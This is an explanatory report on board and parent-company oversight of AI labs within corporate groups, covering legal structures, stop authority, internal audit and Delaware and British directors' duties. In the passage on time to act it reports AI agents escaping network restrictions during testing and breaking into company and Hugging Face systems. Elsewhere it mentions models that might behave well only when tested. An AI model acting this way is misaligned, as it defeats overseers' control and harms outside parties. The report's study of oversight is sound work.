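# Assessing board and parent-company oversight of AI labs inside corporate groups

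## AI labs inside corporate groups: the arrangements and the terms

An AI lab is an organisation that develops advanced AI models. Some labs are free-standing companies, such as Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France. Many others are part of a corporate group, meaning a parent company and the companies it controls. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet. xAI, which makes Grok, has belonged to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba build models with in-house teams. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business.

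In a free-standing lab, the board of directors is the first place to look for someone who can overrule the lab's head. In a corporate group, the lab's head may answer to an executive of the parent company, who answers to the parent's board, which may in turn answer to an owner with most of the votes. Assessing oversight of such a lab means finding out who outside its management can learn of a serious problem and act on it. Describing these arrangements requires a few terms from company law.

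### Companies, boards and divisions

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, employ people, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its shareholders own it. Their shares usually carry votes, and their most important vote is on who sits on the board. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and owes legal duties to the company. The chief executive and the other managers run the business from day to day. A chair leads the board, and in some companies the chair is also the chief executive.

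A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, usually because it has enough votes to choose the directors. A subsidiary keeps its own legal identity and usually has its own directors, although the parent may fill every seat with its own employees. A division is part of a company and has no separate legal identity, even if it has thousands of staff and a famous name. Microsoft AI is a division. Gizmodo gives Mustafa Suleyman's title as chief executive of Microsoft AI, but Microsoft AI has no board of its own that could dismiss him.

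A lab that is purely a division has no board to assess, because it is not a company and so has no directors. It may well have a safety council or a release committee, but management normally creates such bodies and can abolish them. An assessor has to ask the parent's board instead about who its members are, how independent they are, and how often they discuss the risks of a model. That board also oversees the rest of the group.

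SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, lists three business segments: Space, Connectivity and AI. A single board of eight was to oversee the risks of all three, with managers directly responsible for assessing and handling them. The company planned an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations. Neither is dedicated to AI models, though the company could add other committees later.

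A lab's lack of a legal identity also matters when its work leads to a dispute. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini in classified work, provided the purpose is lawful. Over 580 of Google's staff, some of them senior researchers at DeepMind, then put their names to an open letter against it (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). They addressed it to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. The contract was Google's, so the head of the lab could not undo it.

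### Who houses whom

The table shows the arrangements in late 2026. A date in brackets means that the name or reporting line comes from an announcement or press report of that date and may have changed since.

| Lab and parent | Legal form | Top executive of the lab | Reports to | Board that answers for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Run as a division of Google; the group also holds a British subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's |
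| Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta) | Division | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive (2025) | Meta's |
| Microsoft AI (Microsoft) | Division | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | Satya Nadella, chief executive (2024) | Microsoft's |
| Amazon's model teams (Amazon) | Division | Peter DeSantis, senior vice president (2025) | Andy Jassy, chief executive (2025) | Amazon's |
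| Qwen team (Alibaba Group) | Team within the group's cloud business | Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud (2025) | Eddie Wu, chief executive of the group and of Alibaba Cloud (2025) | Alibaba Group's |
| xAI, renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI (SpaceX) | Subsidiary, X.AI Holdings LLC, run as a segment | Michael Nicholls, president (April 2026) | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX (inferred from his role) | SpaceX's |
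| DeepSeek (linked to the fund High-Flyer) | Separate company | Liang Wenfeng, founder (2025) | No known superior; he also co-founded High-Flyer | DeepSeek's own directors, about whom little is public |
| OpenAI Group (OpenAI Foundation) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Sam Altman, chief executive | The board of OpenAI Group | OpenAI Group's, whose members the Foundation appoints (2025) |

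Documents and news reports from 2026 support most of the table's entries for Google DeepMind and xAI, but for Microsoft they support only Suleyman's title. The sources for the names at Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and DeepSeek are older. Senior people in this field change jobs often, so readers should check those rows again before relying on them.

The labs in the table fall roughly into three types of arrangement. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba run their labs as divisions, and Alibaba's Qwen team is one unit inside a larger cloud business. xAI and DeepSeek are separate companies and belong, at least on paper, with the subsidiaries that have their own directors. OpenAI Group has a nonprofit parent and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that the directors must weigh against profit.

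The type of arrangement determines where an assessor has to look. If the lab is a division, the only board is the parent's, and the assessor has to find out how much of the lab's business reaches it. A subsidiary also has its own board, but that board may be a formality. If the parent is a nonprofit, there are again two boards, but the parent's board serves a charitable purpose rather than shareholders, so it matters a good deal whether the same people sit on both.

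DeepSeek fits its type poorly because High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that paid for it, may not own it. Press accounts often describe DeepSeek as an offshoot or subsidiary of the fund, but Chinese company records, as reporters described them in 2025, indicate that Liang Wenfeng is the main owner, through holding partnerships. If so, the fund and the lab are sister companies under Liang, and High-Flyer's managers have no say over DeepSeek except through him.

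### A subsidiary on paper, a division in practice

Google DeepMind is a division, although it contains a legal subsidiary. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and the British company has continued to file accounts and name directors. Google's management of the lab does not follow that company's legal boundary. In 2024, Google announced in *The AI opportunity* that it was moving the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, partly so that new models would reach the app faster. The move was based on how the work fitted together, regardless of which legal entity employed the team's members.

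The changes of August 2026 went further in the same direction. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive, and Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge as a senior vice president who reports to him. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). No one took over the title of chief executive. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the lab to some degree; a Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Both accounts could be true, because a chief executive can give a senior vice president wide freedom and later withdraw it without asking the directors of any subsidiary.

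Hassabis became Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet. A company's chair leads its board, but his title seems to mean something else. 9to5Google describes his job as advising Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues and working with Pichai on strategy, and doesn't mention a board. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had already reported that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An assessor who graded the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited as the lab's overseers would quite possibly be grading people with no say over the release of Gemini.

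xAI has ended up in a similar place by a shorter road. Until SpaceX bought it, the company at the top of xAI was X.AI Holdings Corp., a corporation; afterwards it was X.AI Holdings LLC, a limited liability company, as SpaceX sets out in the prospectus. The change of three or four letters is worth noticing. American corporations must, with few exceptions, have a board. A limited liability company need not, because the law lets its owner manage it directly. So one cannot assume that xAI still has directors of its own, and until someone shows that it does, SpaceX's board is the one to assess.

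SpaceX's management of the lab suggests the same thing. Musk overhauled xAI's top management about a week after the merger, according to CNA's *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO*. By April, SpaceX managers were taking roles at xAI. Mint's *Indian-origin engineers gain leadership roles as Musk's xAI undergoes major overhaul*, which relied on reporting by Business Insider, says Nicholls became president of xAI while remaining a senior vice president of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. The director of Starlink software also took on xAI's data work. When one person holds posts in both the parent and the lab, the lab's reports to the parent may give that person no new information.

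Musk said in October that SpaceXAI would be renamed SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Its parent could change too. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, have each set up a committee of directors to negotiate a possible merger (Singh, *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*). The companies had not agreed any terms when Musk confirmed the committees in October. If they merge, a different board may be responsible for Grok, and any assessment of the present board will be out of date.

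### Who would use an assessment

Investors already buy ratings that come close to an assessment of a lab's oversight. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), a note from a British investment platform, reports the rating firm Sustainalytics' view that SpaceX manages environmental, social and governance issues weakly. That judgement covers the whole group, including the rocket business. The AI unit now brings in more than half of SpaceX's sales, so a shareholder has good reason to want a separate judgement on the lab. An investor could use it to press management, vote on directors, or decide how to price the risk. Selling the shares is a stronger option than voting at SpaceX, where a shareholder's vote has little effect because Musk holds more than half of the voting power, as International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*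 (2026) notes.

More practically, a regulator needs to know whom to address. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026, within days of its release. Anthropic is a free-standing company, so there was little doubt about who had to act. If a lab is part of a corporate group, an order might go to a subsidiary whose directors do not control the servers or the release schedule. With an assessment that identified the people who actually have the authority to stop a model, the regulator would know where to send the order and which groups to inspect before an emergency.

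Customers want to know whether a commitment comes from the lab or its parent. A hospital or bank that builds on a model may have read the lab's published usage limits and safety policy. If the parent can change both, the customer would do better to get the terms that matter written into a contract with the parent, or to choose a supplier whose commitments are harder to reverse.

Oversight arrangements can affect staff personally. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement, after months of internal advocacy that by his account achieved nothing. Nolan reports that he had tried to win over Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Other DeepMind employees in London began trying to unionise in May. With a reliable account of who decides what, Turner might have learned sooner whether anyone he could reach had the power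 to change Google's decision on the contract, though the account would not have changed the decision itself. It would also help a researcher with an offer from such a lab judge how far to trust assurances from the person making the offer.

Members of the public have no contract with a lab and no vote in it, and they would use an assessment mostly to hold someone to account afterwards. Families have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. Such claims must be brought against a legal person, so a division cannot be the defendant. Journalists and campaigners need grades they can compare. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, leaving out Microsoft and Amazon. It grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, which are each part of a larger group, but it grades Meta under the name of the whole group. A reader comparing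 Meta's D+ for governance and accountability with Google DeepMind's C- needs to know that Meta is a parent company and Google DeepMind is a lab inside one.

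## What counts as oversight

Oversight of an AI lab means having the information and power to detect serious problems in the lab's conduct, challenge its decisions, and stop or reverse them. A director who learns about a dangerous model from the news lacks that information. A safety researcher may know the model thoroughly but have no power beyond writing memos about it. Both may appear on the lab's governance chart, so an assessor learns little from counting committees and job titles.

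*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" for much the same thing. It defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and intervene while that can still change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so. The paper distinguishes this from technical control, which is whether engineers can monitor a system and shut it down. A board's order to halt a model has no effect without people who can carry it out.

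Their paper, a preprint from October 2026, makes an argument rather than reporting a finding. They collect fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, but they do not test their proposals on a lab, and they concede that the theories they cite do not show that the proposals would work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in the demand for such reviews. The definition is still useful because an assessor can check its parts separately.

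### The parts of oversight

Oversight first requires information. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Helen Toner, then a director, later said that nobody had told the board about the launch in advance and that it found out on Twitter, Silicon UK reported. In Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, she describes the chief executive as the board's main source of information about the company and says directors cannot work with one whose word they do not trust. Toner lost her seat in the dispute that followed, so this is one side's account. The problem can be worse in a corporate group, because news from the lab may pass through both the lab's head and the parent's chief executive before it reaches a director.

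Overseers also need independence, meaning their pay and career prospects should not depend on the decision going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. Few overseers of AI labs are that independent, so an assessor will usually have to judge how independent they are.

Overseers also need time to act. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, so overseers have to stop the release beforehand. Google can withdraw Gemini from its servers, but it cannot undo harm already done. Overseers can also run out of time because nobody understands what is happening. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, got round network restrictions during internal training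 and testing. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but its wider significance became clear only in a July audit.

Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a model's training, internal use or release. That incident also shows that this power has to cover more than release. The agents were still under evaluation when they reached outside systems, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them.

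Finally, oversight requires a consequence for someone who could have acted and did not. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish having to explain a decision from facing correction or a penalty if the explanation is poor. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, seeking payment for alleged violations and a court order requiring the company to develop and test its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). Such a penalty falls on the company and may not affect the individual who failed to act. Heavy personal penalties, however, lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. The preprint gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

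To find out whether a lab has real oversight, the authors would question it in public and accept an answer only if it contained four things:

- the name of the person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has done either.

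A lab that says its safety council reviews all major launches has supplied none of these. In an invented example of a better answer, the lab names its head of safety and says she has had the power to halt any training run since 1 March. She has reviewed forty decisions, six of which changed. Nobody has used the power to halt a run yet, but the lab rehearsed a halt in May with an outside observer present.

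Directors decide by vote, so no board could strictly meet a requirement to name a single decision-maker. A sensible adaptation is to record how each director voted and to name one person who can order a temporary halt until the board meets.

### Management, advice, audit and ownership

A lab's chief executive can usually stop a training run faster than anyone else, but this is management rather than oversight, because the executive is reviewing their own decision. In a corporate group, one person can be both a manager and an overseer. Sundar Pichai manages Google and can also overrule Koray Kavukcuoglu on a Gemini release, so he oversees the lab, though not very independently, because he also answers for Google's sales. Alphabet's board has to oversee decisions made at Pichai's own level, such as Google's agreement with the US Department of Defense.

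Expert, timely advice can fail to change a company's decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to its Bing search engine, but Microsoft went ahead.

An auditor examines a company's conduct against some standard and reports on it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but class it as audit, because the evaluators cannot halt anything. By contrast, they note, a bank does not decide whether its supervisor gets paid, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. This contrast slightly understates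 what auditors can do, since a report may have as much effect as an order if it reaches someone with stop authority in time and that person is willing to act.

An owner can replace the board, but this is slow, and having that power does not by itself keep the owner informed about what the lab is doing. A parent may own all of a subsidiary and still know little about its training runs. At SpaceX, Elon Musk is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so he can get the information and give orders, but he is not independent of the decisions under review.

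### The three lines model

Many large companies divide risk management according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line consists of the teams that make and deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists, for example in compliance or security, who help and challenge those teams. The third line consists of internal auditors, who examine whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. In an AI lab, the researchers who train a model would belong to the first line, and a team that checks their work against safety thresholds would belong to the second.

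Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most advanced models need the third line, internal audit, as well. He reasons that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can give the board an estimate of how large the risks are, but the board also needs someone to report how far it can trust that estimate.

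He would have internal auditors look closely at a lab's tests for dangerous capabilities. The lab may never have run the test that matters, and test results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also record only what a model does, which would be misleading if the model could recognise a test and behave well during it.

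The auditors could also check whether a lab follows its safety framework, its published policy on limiting severe risks. Such frameworks commit labs to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors might find out whether people reached that conclusion honestly by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

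Schuett also proposes that internal audit receive reports from staff who fear retaliation and pass their reports to the board. OpenAI's employees might have used such a channel. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), they worried in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the company ignored their warnings.

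Schuett concedes three limits to internal audit. It can delay releases, and he thinks an audit could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Finally, the benefits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both AI and auditing. His evidence comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. He found no public information suggesting that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function to study, though some may have set one up since he last revised the paper in 2024.

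For a lab inside a group, it is often more useful to ask what the parent's auditors do. Schuett says that most listed companies have adopted the three lines model, which includes internal audit. A parent like Alphabet or Meta therefore probably has internal auditors already. But internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and an audit of the group's accounts does not cover a model's safety tests. An assessor should ask whether the auditors have ever examined such tests and whether the directors saw the result.

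### Committees without a veto, and vetoes without a use

A safety committee that can see every test result and question every launch, but cannot hold one back, is hard to classify. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body to the board, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. A committee like this contributes to oversight if it can take a disagreement to someone with the authority to stop the launch, and the launch waits for the answer. Otherwise, it is only giving advice.

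A veto that nobody has ever used is more ambiguous. Managers may be dropping bad proposals because they expect a refusal, or the holder may be afraid to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. So a record of smaller interventions does not prove that an overseer will use its strongest power. A high number of stops is also ambiguous, since it may reflect vigilant supervision or a badly run lab. The number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative. It is also useful to rehearse the veto by having its holder order a halt to a minor training run while an observer times how long the engineers take to comply.

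A power may be weak even if it has been used. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, as Fan and Nguyen's law review article recounts. Staff and Microsoft, the lead investor, pressed for his return, and he was back within days.

In a third kind of case, an executive chairs the body that reviews them. A chair usually sets the agenda and influences which papers the members see, so this damages both information and independence, even if all the other members are independent. The other members can repair some of the damage by choosing another chair for the discussion, meeting without the executive, and hearing from someone the executive cannot dismiss. None of this helps much if the executive can also remove the members. An executive with an ordinary seat is less of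 a problem. Altman had one on OpenAI's board, and the other directors still dismissed him.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that looked, from outside, like a working check on releases. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that met them went to the board for review before its first release or its use in a further product. Microsoft said the companies had applied this process to several advanced models, including GPT-4.

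In 2022, by later accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users did not know which model they were using.

OpenAI's own directors apparently knew nothing about the test in India. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that Altman did not tell them about it. It also says that he told them the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the board had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was among the red flags that led the directors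 to dismiss Altman.

The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The accounts agree on the main point, but they probably draw on some of the same insiders, so they corroborate each other less than their number suggests. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, Windows Central reports. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models", but that does not settle which model it used two years later. On these accounts, Microsoft probably tested GPT-4 in India. The claim that the joint board had not approved the test is well reported, but without the board's minutes an outsider cannot tell whether its members had the power to forbid the test or merely expected Microsoft to ask.

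Microsoft's description of the board can be accurate even if the reports are true, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023 but had no say over a limited test some months earlier. The thresholds determined when a review was due, but Microsoft already had the model and ran the search engine, so in practice the board's approval mattered only if Microsoft's managers chose to wait for it. An assessor of a similar body should therefore ask whether anyone can withhold the model until the review is finished.

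Altman faced the only known consequence, although Microsoft had run the test. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer made a related allegation that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said a board cannot accept such conduct. The lawyer had asked Schizer to assume those facts, so his testimony bears on what a board should do about a skipped review but is not evidence that Altman skipped one.

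### Whether a board can judge fast technical decisions

An obvious objection is that directors are the wrong people for this work. It rests on four premises:

1. Deciding whether to release or halt a model requires a technical understanding of it.
2. Directors, especially those of a large parent company, lack that understanding.
3. The decisions come up faster than a board can meet.
4. The board's information comes from the executives whose decision it is reviewing.

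If all four are true, a board can only approve what management has already decided, and its approval makes the decision look safer than it is.

Directors can oversee an AI lab without expertise in machine learning. They largely lack it, and adding one expert to SpaceX's board would not change that very much, since the board has rockets and satellites to oversee as well as Grok. But a board can require that people who did not build the model complete certain tests before its release, and it can check whether they have done so. For this, directors need to know what evidence they asked for and whether they got it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish such conditions in advance. A lab might have to complete specified tests, review serious incidents, and either resolve the remaining uncertainties or openly accept them before it takes the next step. They compare this to medical trials,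 in which researchers define success beforehand so that they cannot change the standard afterwards.

Conditions set in advance also speed up oversight, because the board need not meet for every decision if someone at the lab can halt work whenever the conditions are not met. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and managers may not punish them for doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that labs publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither figure shows that a model is safe. But if the lab starts training the next model while serious questions about the last one are still open, even directors without technical training can recognize a sign that checking is falling behind.

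As for the executives' hold on information, internal auditors and outside evaluators can loosen it, subject to the risk that managers capture them too.

But someone has to write the conditions and decide whether the lab has met them. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that rules move discretion rather than remove it. If the lab's own managers write the conditions, they can make them so narrow that they never apply. Conditions also work best for events that somebody foresaw. In the Hugging Face case, a rule requiring a review of every serious incident would not have helped in May, because the engineers who saw the strange traffic did not yet understand that it was serious.

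The reply is therefore convincing for planned decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, because everyone knows they are coming. It is weaker for surprises during training and internal use, when directors have to rely on an engineer who notices something odd and is allowed to stop the work before anyone is sure what it means. Besides meeting their legal duty to monitor the company, directors can give the engineer that permission in advance and make sure no one loses their job over a false alarm.

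## What a parent company can decide for its lab

Most parent companies have several powers over their labs. They can choose the lab's directors, veto some of its decisions, set its budget, hire and pay its head, arrange who reports to whom, own its models, and decide which products use them. A board needs some power of this kind before it can promise the lab's engineers that nobody will punish them for stopping work on a suspicion. Few parents publish a list of these powers, so an assessor has to work them out from filings, contracts and events.

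### The levers and the traces they leave

A parent can appoint and remove a lab's directors only if the lab is itself a company. Under Delaware law, whoever holds most of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, and a sole shareholder can do so by signing a document, without a meeting. In Britain, section 168 of the Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, whatever the director's contract says. They must give 28 days' notice and hold a meeting, at which the director may speak. Many subsidiaries have articles of association (the company's internal rules) that let the parent skip these steps and dismiss a director by letter. British companies must report each change of director to Companies House, a public register, so an assessor can spot an unannounced dismissal.

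A reserved matter is a decision that a subsidiary may not take without its parent's consent. Typical examples are large loans, acquisitions and the issue of new shares. A parent could add the release of any model above a stated level of capability, which would let it block releases but not training. The list is normally in the subsidiary's articles of association, which are public in Britain, or in a shareholders' agreement, which is usually private. A division cannot have reserved matters in this sense. Its nearest equivalent is an internal schedule of who may approve what, which outsiders rarely see unless a court orders the company to produce it.

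A parent also sets the lab's budget. If it owns the data centres, it can divide the chips between training, safety testing and serving customers. In an emergency, control of the servers may matter more than a board seat, because whoever runs them can end a training run in minutes. Listed parents publish results by segment, which gives some idea of how much they spend on AI. SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, whereas Alphabet has reported the cost of developing its general AI models under group-wide activities, along with various corporate costs. Groups rarely disclose how they divide chips between a lab's safety tests and its next model.

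A parent company can also choose who runs its lab, as Sundar Pichai did in August 2026 when he put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind. Companies usually announce such appointments but often don't disclose the terms of pay. Listed American companies must disclose what they pay the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. A lab head outside this group could have a bonus tied to launch dates without any outsider knowing. An assessor should ask for the bonus criteria, because someone who loses money by delaying a release has a reason to keep quiet about a problem.

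Reporting lines affect what the parent learns. Announcements and organisation charts show the official lines, and lawsuits sometimes reveal the ones people actually use. According to a press release on Publicnow (2021), two internal Shell documents in a case about oil pollution in Nigeria showed that the group's companies generally took formal decisions only after the managers of the relevant business line had given advice and consent. An assessor who read only a Shell subsidiary's minutes would have seen its formal approval but missed the managers' earlier consent.

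A lab may train a model without owning it. Contracts between companies in the group can give the model and its training data to the parent or a sister company, and the lab then needs permission to use its own work. If a lab's accounts show that its income consists of fees for research services to other group companies, those companies probably own the results. Ownership and physical possession of the model matter most when the parent and the lab disagree. A parent that holds the model weights can use the model without waiting for anyone's approval, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India.

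The parent's choice of products and customers is the easiest of its decisions to observe, because launches are public. Google's agreement with the US Department of Defense is an example of such a choice. An assessor can sometimes tell whether the parent waited for the lab to finish testing by comparing a product's launch date with the date of the model's published safety tests. Products that the parent decided against would be better evidence of restraint, but they are much harder to find.

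The parent company can use any of these powers to speed up a release as well as to stop one. For example, it can withhold chips from a dangerous training run or add chips to finish it sooner.

### Whose interests a subsidiary's directors serve

Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, the directors of a subsidiary lab would have little legal basis to resist a reckless instruction from the parent.

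The leading case involved Panhandle Eastern, a pipeline company that owned all of Anadarko, an oil and gas producer. In August 1986 Panhandle decided to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders on 1 October. On 30 September, the last day of full ownership, Anadarko's board met to vote on contracts that favoured Panhandle. One of them, by Anadarko's account, settled Panhandle's past obligations for less than ten cents on the dollar. Anadarko's general counsel warned the directors that approving unfair contracts would breach a duty to the people about to become shareholders. Five directors took part. The only one with no tie to Panhandle and one who sat on both boards protested, but the other three, all Panhandle insiders, approved the contracts and then resigned. The new board cancelled the contracts, and Anadarko sued.

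In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* (1988), Justice Walsh wrote that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it only in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders. Anadarko lost because its directors owed no loyalty to its future shareholders until they received their shares, even though investors had been trading the shares in advance for weeks.

A director of a wholly owned lab who delayed a lucrative model to protect the public would therefore have to justify the delay as good for the parent. The director could often do this, because a disaster would cost the parent a great deal. But if the parent's board has considered the risk and accepted it, the director has almost no argument left. If outsiders own some of the lab's shares, however, its directors owe duties to them too. In either case, directors may not break the law, even if the parent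 wants them to.

British directors owe their duties to the company itself. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to act in the way they honestly think most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also consider employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation, among other things. Section 173 requires them to use independent judgement, but they may follow restrictions in the company's constitution, including those that reserve matters for the parent.

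A director of DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google DeepMind's British company, could cite these sections when refusing an instruction. But the Alphabet group owns the whole company, so acting for the shareholders' benefit means acting for the group's. Members of the public cannot enforce the duty. In practice, only the company or a shareholder acting on its behalf can, and the parent controls both. The parent can also use section 168 to remove a director who keeps refusing. Such a director has better grounds for refusing than one in Delaware, but is no better protected from removal. A recorded refusal may still be useful as evidence. Anadarko's two dissenters did not save their company from the contracts, but they left evidence that people in the room had thought the terms unfair.

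### The parent board's duty to monitor

Since a subsidiary's directors serve the parent, much depends on what the law demands of the parent's own board. In Delaware, directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings them timely information about its business and its legal compliance. Chancellor William Allen set out this duty in 1996 in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (published by Justia). Caremark, a healthcare company, had faced criminal charges over payments to people who referred patients to it, and shareholders claimed that the directors should have noticed. Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little because he considered their claims extremely weak.

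Allen left the level of detail to the board's judgement. He also listed decisions that a board must authorise itself, such as mergers, fundamental changes in the business, and the chief executive's appointment and pay. Releasing a model would not normally be among them. A parent's board can leave releases to managers, provided it has a way of hearing about the serious ones.

Under Delaware law, a claimant can now prove a breach by showing either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless. A decision that a properly informed board makes in good faith is safe from this kind of claim even if a judge later thinks it, in Allen's words, "stupid" or "egregious".

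Most claims fail before trial. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must either ask the board to bring it or persuade the court that asking would be futile because too many directors have a conflict of interest. *2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes the low success rate mainly to this hurdle and the need to prove bad faith. Claimants also need evidence of what a board did not discuss, which they usually seek through a right to inspect company records. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, largely to formal documents such as minutes.

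The Forum notes that courts have become more receptive in recent years to claims that directors failed in their oversight. The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill, et al* (2019) was a turning point. It revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) recounts that the company's products had spread listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. According to JD Supra, the claimant alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell had met some of its regulators' requirements, but this did not show that its directors monitored anything. The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" for the company (quoted by the law firm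 Gibson Dunn, 2019) and held that directors must at least try to monitor such a risk.

Blue Bell was also a corporate group. The National Law Review's *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Suit Against Blue Bell Officers and Directors* explains that the directors facing the claim sat on the board of a company two levels above the partnership that ran the business. The Supreme Court still let the claim against them proceed. A parent's directors therefore cannot assume that a risk is someone else's responsibility just because it arises in a subsidiary.

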